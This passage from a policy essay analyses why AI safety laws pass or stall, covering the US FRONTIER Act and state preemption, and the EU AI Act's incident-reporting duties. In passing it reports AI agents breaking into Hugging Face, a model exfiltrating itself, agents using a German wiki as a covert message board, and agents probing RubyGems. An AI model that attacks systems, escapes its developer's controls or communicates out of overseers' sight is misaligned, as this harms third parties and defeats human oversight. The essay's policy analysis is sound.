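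Committee rules also slowed AI legislation. The June draft covered research funding, school curricula and worker training as well as safety, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. In July the House Science Committee approved the bills it received, while the FRONTIER Act went mainly to Energy and Commerce, where it remained pending. The first parts to pass a committee were largely federal programmes that cost developers little, much as bills on government's own work did best in the Brookings study of state legislatures. But the FRONTIER Act arrived just before the recess, so it is too early to attribute its delay to the costs it would impose on developers.

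### The argument over state laws

Preemption has caused more trouble than any of the safety duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt at preemption, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with AI laws that the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed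 statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a privacy group disputed the government's authority at each step.

The moratorium would have given safety campaigners nothing in return for giving up the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI, but it would also have required the largest developers to have outside audits every six months. Both the freeze and the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

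In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to cover only transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. That won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the clause and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). On 19 November Trahan narrowed the clause again, to "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law that protects people more than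 the federal one does.

Each change pleased campaigners and gave companies less reason to want the bill. In the earlier example, ten possible state laws had an expected cost to Tamarack of $20 million a year, so a federal law that cost $12 million and replaced them all was cheaper. If five of the ten would be stricter than the federal law, those five would survive under floor preemption. At $4 million each with a 50% chance of passing, they would add $10 million. Tamarack would then expect to pay $22 million, which is $2 million more than with no federal law. If complying with the federal law also covered half the work those states required, the total would be only $17 million and Tamarack would still gain. A company's view of the redraft should therefore depend heavily on how much it expects the stricter state laws to differ from the federal one.

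Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has argued that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure is still a useful sign of what the lobby thinks is at stake, because it far exceeds any estimate of the cost of audits or incident reports.

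This is much like the deadlock over data-breach notification after Equifax. In September Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he was right, the two sides mostly agreed about the duties and disagreed about who besides Congress could impose them.

### The president

Trump has opposed binding AI rules even when they were mild. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The clearest evidence comes from Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill in 2026 resembling California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that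 it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

Fiefia's bill had some duties that SB 53 lacks, including child-protection plans for popular chatbots. It would still have cost the largest developers little, yet the White House opposed it. A president may object to regulation in principle, or to letting states write it, whatever it costs companies. He may also be acting for companies that fear a precedent, and it isn't clear from the letter which was the case.

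A hostile president can outweigh considerable public concern. Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of passing the House, then a 60% chance of passing the Senate, and then a 10% chance of being signed or having a veto overridden. Its overall chance of becoming law is about 5%. If a new incident raised the first two figures to 95% and 80% but did not sway the president, the overall chance would still be under 8%.

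### Did the White House accord replace a mandate?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The timing gives little reason to think the accord delayed a mandate, since the FRONTIER Act was already stuck when the companies signed, and the House was away until November. The accord also did not satisfy the people who wanted a law. Trahan's redraft came seven weeks later and was stricter than her first bill, and Anthropic circulated draft legislation even though it had signed the accord.

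California's governor treated the accord as an argument for regulation. On 18 November Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations that the state require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the power to order emergency shutdowns. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) contrasts this with Washington, which "leaves AI companies to police themselves".

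The accord could still block a mandate by letting the president, and Republicans reluctant to oppose him, argue that one is unnecessary. It could instead prepare the way for a mandate, depending on what the auditors examine, but two months is too short a time to tell. If they get the access that Brundage and colleagues describe at level 2, a federal audit duty would require little more of the six signatories. If they only confirm that a board committee exists, the duty would cost the signatories about as much as it would have without the accord.

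### Polls and the November elections

In polls, Americans support AI rules by margins that few other issues reach. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% favoured requiring developers to meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed AI development. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, 70% called such organisations "an important first step" for AI safety. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

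These questions mention a drawback, slower development, so the answers are more informative than simple approval. But people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and few have an opinion about verification organisations until someone describes one to them. The Fathom survey also came before the Hugging Face attack. If most people already supported outside checks in 2025, the attack can't have created that support, and the support alone had not produced a federal law.

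How much voters care matters more for Culpepper's argument. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many had data centres in mind. Wiblin, who wants strong AI legislation, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against Republicans.

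Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They need 60 votes, and so four Republicans, to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most Senate bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if everyone votes. The permitting bill, though successful, fell short of two-thirds in both chambers.

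The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills and now proposes federal safety standards with independent verification. A new caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

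The elections may matter as much in the states as in Congress. Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, so developers can expect more state bills in 2027. That should make a single federal law more attractive to them, provided it overrides state laws.

### Predictions for the new Congress

If the cost explanation is right, the Congress that opens in January 2027 is likely to pass incident reporting before audits, and to drop or severely limit the emergency powers. Wiblin thinks there may be supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls. The explanation would be less plausible if a bill requiring only incident reporting stalled while an audit mandate passed, or if Trump vetoed a reporting bill that the main developers had not opposed.

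By January the Hugging Face attack will be six months old. If the attention view is right, the bills will probably stall without a new shock, however little they cost. After a more harmful incident, Congress will probably pass an existing bill within weeks or months, with its expensive duties largely intact. A fair test requires defining now what counts as a more harmful incident, for instance one in which AI kills a person or shuts down a hospital or power grid for a day.

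In November, a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China led legislators to revive several stalled bills on chip exports, and the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding restrictions to the defence bill. Congress had not passed them by 1 December, but leaders responded faster than they did to the hacking.

If the industry-support view is right, a bill's passage depends on whether it preempts state laws. Developers would back a bill that replaces those laws and lose interest in one that only sets a federal minimum, and the Republicans whose votes are needed to override a veto would do the same. If Congress passed a federal minimum despite developers' objections, that would be strong evidence against this view.

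Some outcomes would fit all three explanations, such as a reporting law that overrode state laws and passed a month after a new disaster. Congress might also put a reporting duty in the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The vote would then be weak evidence of members' views of the duty, and a researcher would have to look at which clauses the negotiators kept and who had asked them to.

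## Did Europe need cheap compliance to pass binding rules?

The European Union had a law on model evaluation and incident reporting two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. No AI disaster preceded the law, and three of the EU's largest governments had tried to prevent binding rules for general-purpose models. If the attention view is right, something other than a disaster must explain why the law passed. If the cost explanation is right, the duties must have been cheap, at least for whoever could have blocked them.

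### How the model rules got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, so it placed few requirements on developers of general-purpose models. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a draft that extended some duties to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a much stricter version that would have required developers of all "foundation models" to test them with the help of independent experts.

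*Empires of Exceptionalism*, a think-tank paper by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano that is critical of the Act, calls ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" and suggests that the whole law might have failed without it. Birkland would probably not count the release as a focusing event, because ChatGPT had caused no disaster, but it drew the attention of governments around the world at the same time.

They also credit the elections of spring 2024, when candidates wanted a finished law to show voters. The elections explain the rush to finish better than the law's content, because negotiators had settled the model rules by December 2023. Third, they argue that France and Germany feared separate national laws would let smaller countries attract investment with looser rules. This resembles defensive preemption, except that governments wanted the single rule.

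The Act was signed almost 38 months after it was proposed, but only about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and 12 months after the Parliament's draft. By any of these counts it was slower than California's SB 53, though an EU law needs approval from both a parliament and a council of 27 governments.

### What France, Germany and Italy wanted

In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness.

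In November France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the models themselves. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could add them if companies broke their codes. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, which the rest of the Act already covered.

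The price of testing probably wasn't the main objection. Mistral AI, a French start-up, had raised €105 million that June. The Future Society estimated that complying with the Parliament's draft would cost about €1 million for a model as large as GPT-4. That was about 1% of what Mistral had raised, and its models were far smaller than GPT-4.

Concern about competitiveness fits the evidence better. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both governments hoped these companies would catch up with their American rivals. A former French digital minister was advising Mistral. After the deal, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. Italy had no start-up of similar prominence, so this concern explains its position less well.

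The three governments may have sincerely preferred codes, but a code without penalties is a pledge, and they were proposing it instead of a mandate.

### The December agreement

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. GPT-4 was probably above that line at the time, and nothing that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released came near it.

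The three governments also got their codes of practice, but as a way for developers to show that they complied with legal duties, which carried fines. The duties would apply from August 2025, and the Commission would be able to impose fines from August 2026, 32 months after the deal.

The threshold exempted, for the moment, the companies that the objecting governments most wanted to protect from the expensive duties. Most of the cost fell on American developers, which could lobby in Brussels but had no government with a vote in the Council. So the cost explanation still holds here in a narrower form, in which the cost to companies that a voting government cared about mattered more than the cost to the industry as a whole. But the Parliament might have accepted a threshold without any pressure, because the most powerful models plausibly pose the most danger.

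### What Article 55 asks for

A developer first has to work out whether the rules cover it. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model is harmless even so. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, so if Tamarack trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have European duties for that model but none under SB 53.

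Article 55 then imposes four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Tamarack, 3% is $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If the size of the penalty determined whether rules were cheap to comply with, Europe's would not be.

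### The Code and the companies that signed it

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, replaced "without undue delay" with deadlines of two to 15 days and turned the duty to evaluate into the sequence of tests and reports that Tamarack followed earlier. Much of the Code was familiar to the leading developers. OpenAI says the framework it uses to show how it meets the Code builds on its Preparedness Framework, its existing policy on dangerous capabilities. The fixed deadlines, the full reports to a regulator and the need to justify not using outside evaluators were a bigger change.

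Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach.

xAI's choice is the more informative of the two refusals. A company that disliked the rest of the Code accepted the part that contains evaluation and incident reporting, which suggests that these were not the expensive part. But a signature can also be a way to buy lighter supervision, because the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust".

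### Was the Hugging Face attack a "serious incident"?

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths and damaged no machines.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a LawAI essay by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, argues that the problem arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems (products with a particular purpose) and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. Of the four results, only harm to property could plausibly cover the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

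In its guidelines, the Commission tries to fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", with self-exfiltration and cyberattacks as examples. This phrase could be read to cover only attacks on a model. LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by a model, because a model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker. The Code has similar wording. However, neither document binds courts, and the Code does not bind non-signatories.

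It is also uncertain which models the Act covers. It mainly applies to models on the EU market, but an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the break-in, also took part. Because the reporting duty applies when a model "directly or indirectly" leads to an incident, LawAI considers Sol's involvement enough to make the whole event reportable, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, the break-in might not have been reportable.

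Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads the Act more narrowly. He points out that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and he ties the reporting duty to market access. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The broad reading seems better to me, because the Act requires developers to run adversarial tests, and it would be odd if an accident during such a test could never trigger the reporting duty. But the objection about unreleased models is serious, and no court has ruled on it.

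The market limit also gives developers a way to reduce their obligations. Yew and colleagues predicted in 2025 that some companies would comply with the letter of the Act while distancing their models from the EU market. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal research reduces its obligations in much the same way, even if it isn't trying to avoid them.

### What companies have reported

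Commission officials said in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew (*The Indian Express' EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission could not yet fine anyone. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office.

Its other incidents are less clear. Between 11 May and 2 July, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to a German wiki, using it as a message board, according to researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In early September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met any deadline.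 Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on 18 September that the company had not reported the wiki case, but the spokesman's on-the-record confirmation is stronger evidence.

A third incident was not formally reported. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and independent researchers made this public in September. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

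The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic gave it voluntarily insufficient. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies do file reports but that Brussels lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

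Because each company decides which of its incidents count, a reporting duty this unclear costs little until a regulator insists on its own interpretation. That may partly explain why the duty itself met so little resistance. Even so, it has produced reports that American states probably could not have demanded. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

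For California, LawAI recommends a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, that a company must report even if no one is harmed. For Europe, it suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions, as aviation does. That would address the legal exposure that seems to worry developers more than the paperwork does.

### Why the EU postponed other rules

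In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, such as Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models. The EU later granted part of this request. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses but kept the dates for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine model developers began six days later, as planned.

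| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Probably fewer than 20 developers, mostly American | Providers and users of AI for hiring, credit, medical devices and much else |
| Detailed guidance | Code of Practice, July 2025 | Technical standards, still late in 2026 |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | National authorities |
| Original start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products |
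| Start after the Omnibus | Unchanged | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The cost explanation fits this contrast well. The postponed duties are the ones behind the 17% estimate, and they fall on a great many European companies, some of them small. But according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law's recitals attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The model rules depended on neither. These delays are partly a matter of cost, since a company that has to comply before the standards exist must guess what to build and may have to rebuild it. They would also have been a practical problem even if compliance had been free.

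The Hugging Face attack probably didn't protect the model rules, because legislators must have settled most of the text before the attack became public on 16 July. The Omnibus was also only partly a retreat. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two bans it added, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

### Could the duties have passed alone?

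A law like the AI Act needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35%. France, Germany and Italy together represent about 47%, so they needed one more government to block a law. A separate law on general-purpose models could well have failed in the Council in November 2023.

Governments that opposed the AI Act's duties on models would have lost more by blocking the whole Act than by accepting the duties. Suppose a government values a single European rulebook for AI at €100 million and puts the harm from the model duties at €40 million. It would vote against the duties alone, but for a package containing both, which leaves it €60 million better off. If it put the harm at €120 million, it would reject the package too. A government will therefore accept a duty it dislikes if it thinks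 the harm is smaller than the value of everything else in the package.

Passing a duty inside a larger bill works only if opponents can't remove it. The three governments tried to remove this one, but failed because the Parliament also had to approve the Act and insisted on binding rules. Congress used the same method in 1986, when it passed the chemical-reporting duty inside the renewal of Superfund. In 2026, by contrast, committee rules led the sponsors of the federal AI draft to split their package.

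It is uncertain whether the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models helped the rest of the Act pass, or the reverse. If Lee-Makiyama and Lozano are right about ChatGPT, alarm about these models may have saved the rules on hiring software and medical devices. The Omnibus is some evidence for this, because governments could have used it to postpone the model duties without giving up the rest of the Act, but they postponed the rest instead.

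The package also left a defect, because a definition written for products now determines which accidents involving models are reported to the AI Office. A binding correction would require an amendment, and a short one about incidents at a few large developers would closely resemble the separate law that Europe never voted on. If governments passed it after the events of 2026, that would show the reporting duty could by then pass without the package, although the incidents might be the reason. If they rejected it while extending another part of the Act, the package would look much more important to the duty's original passage.
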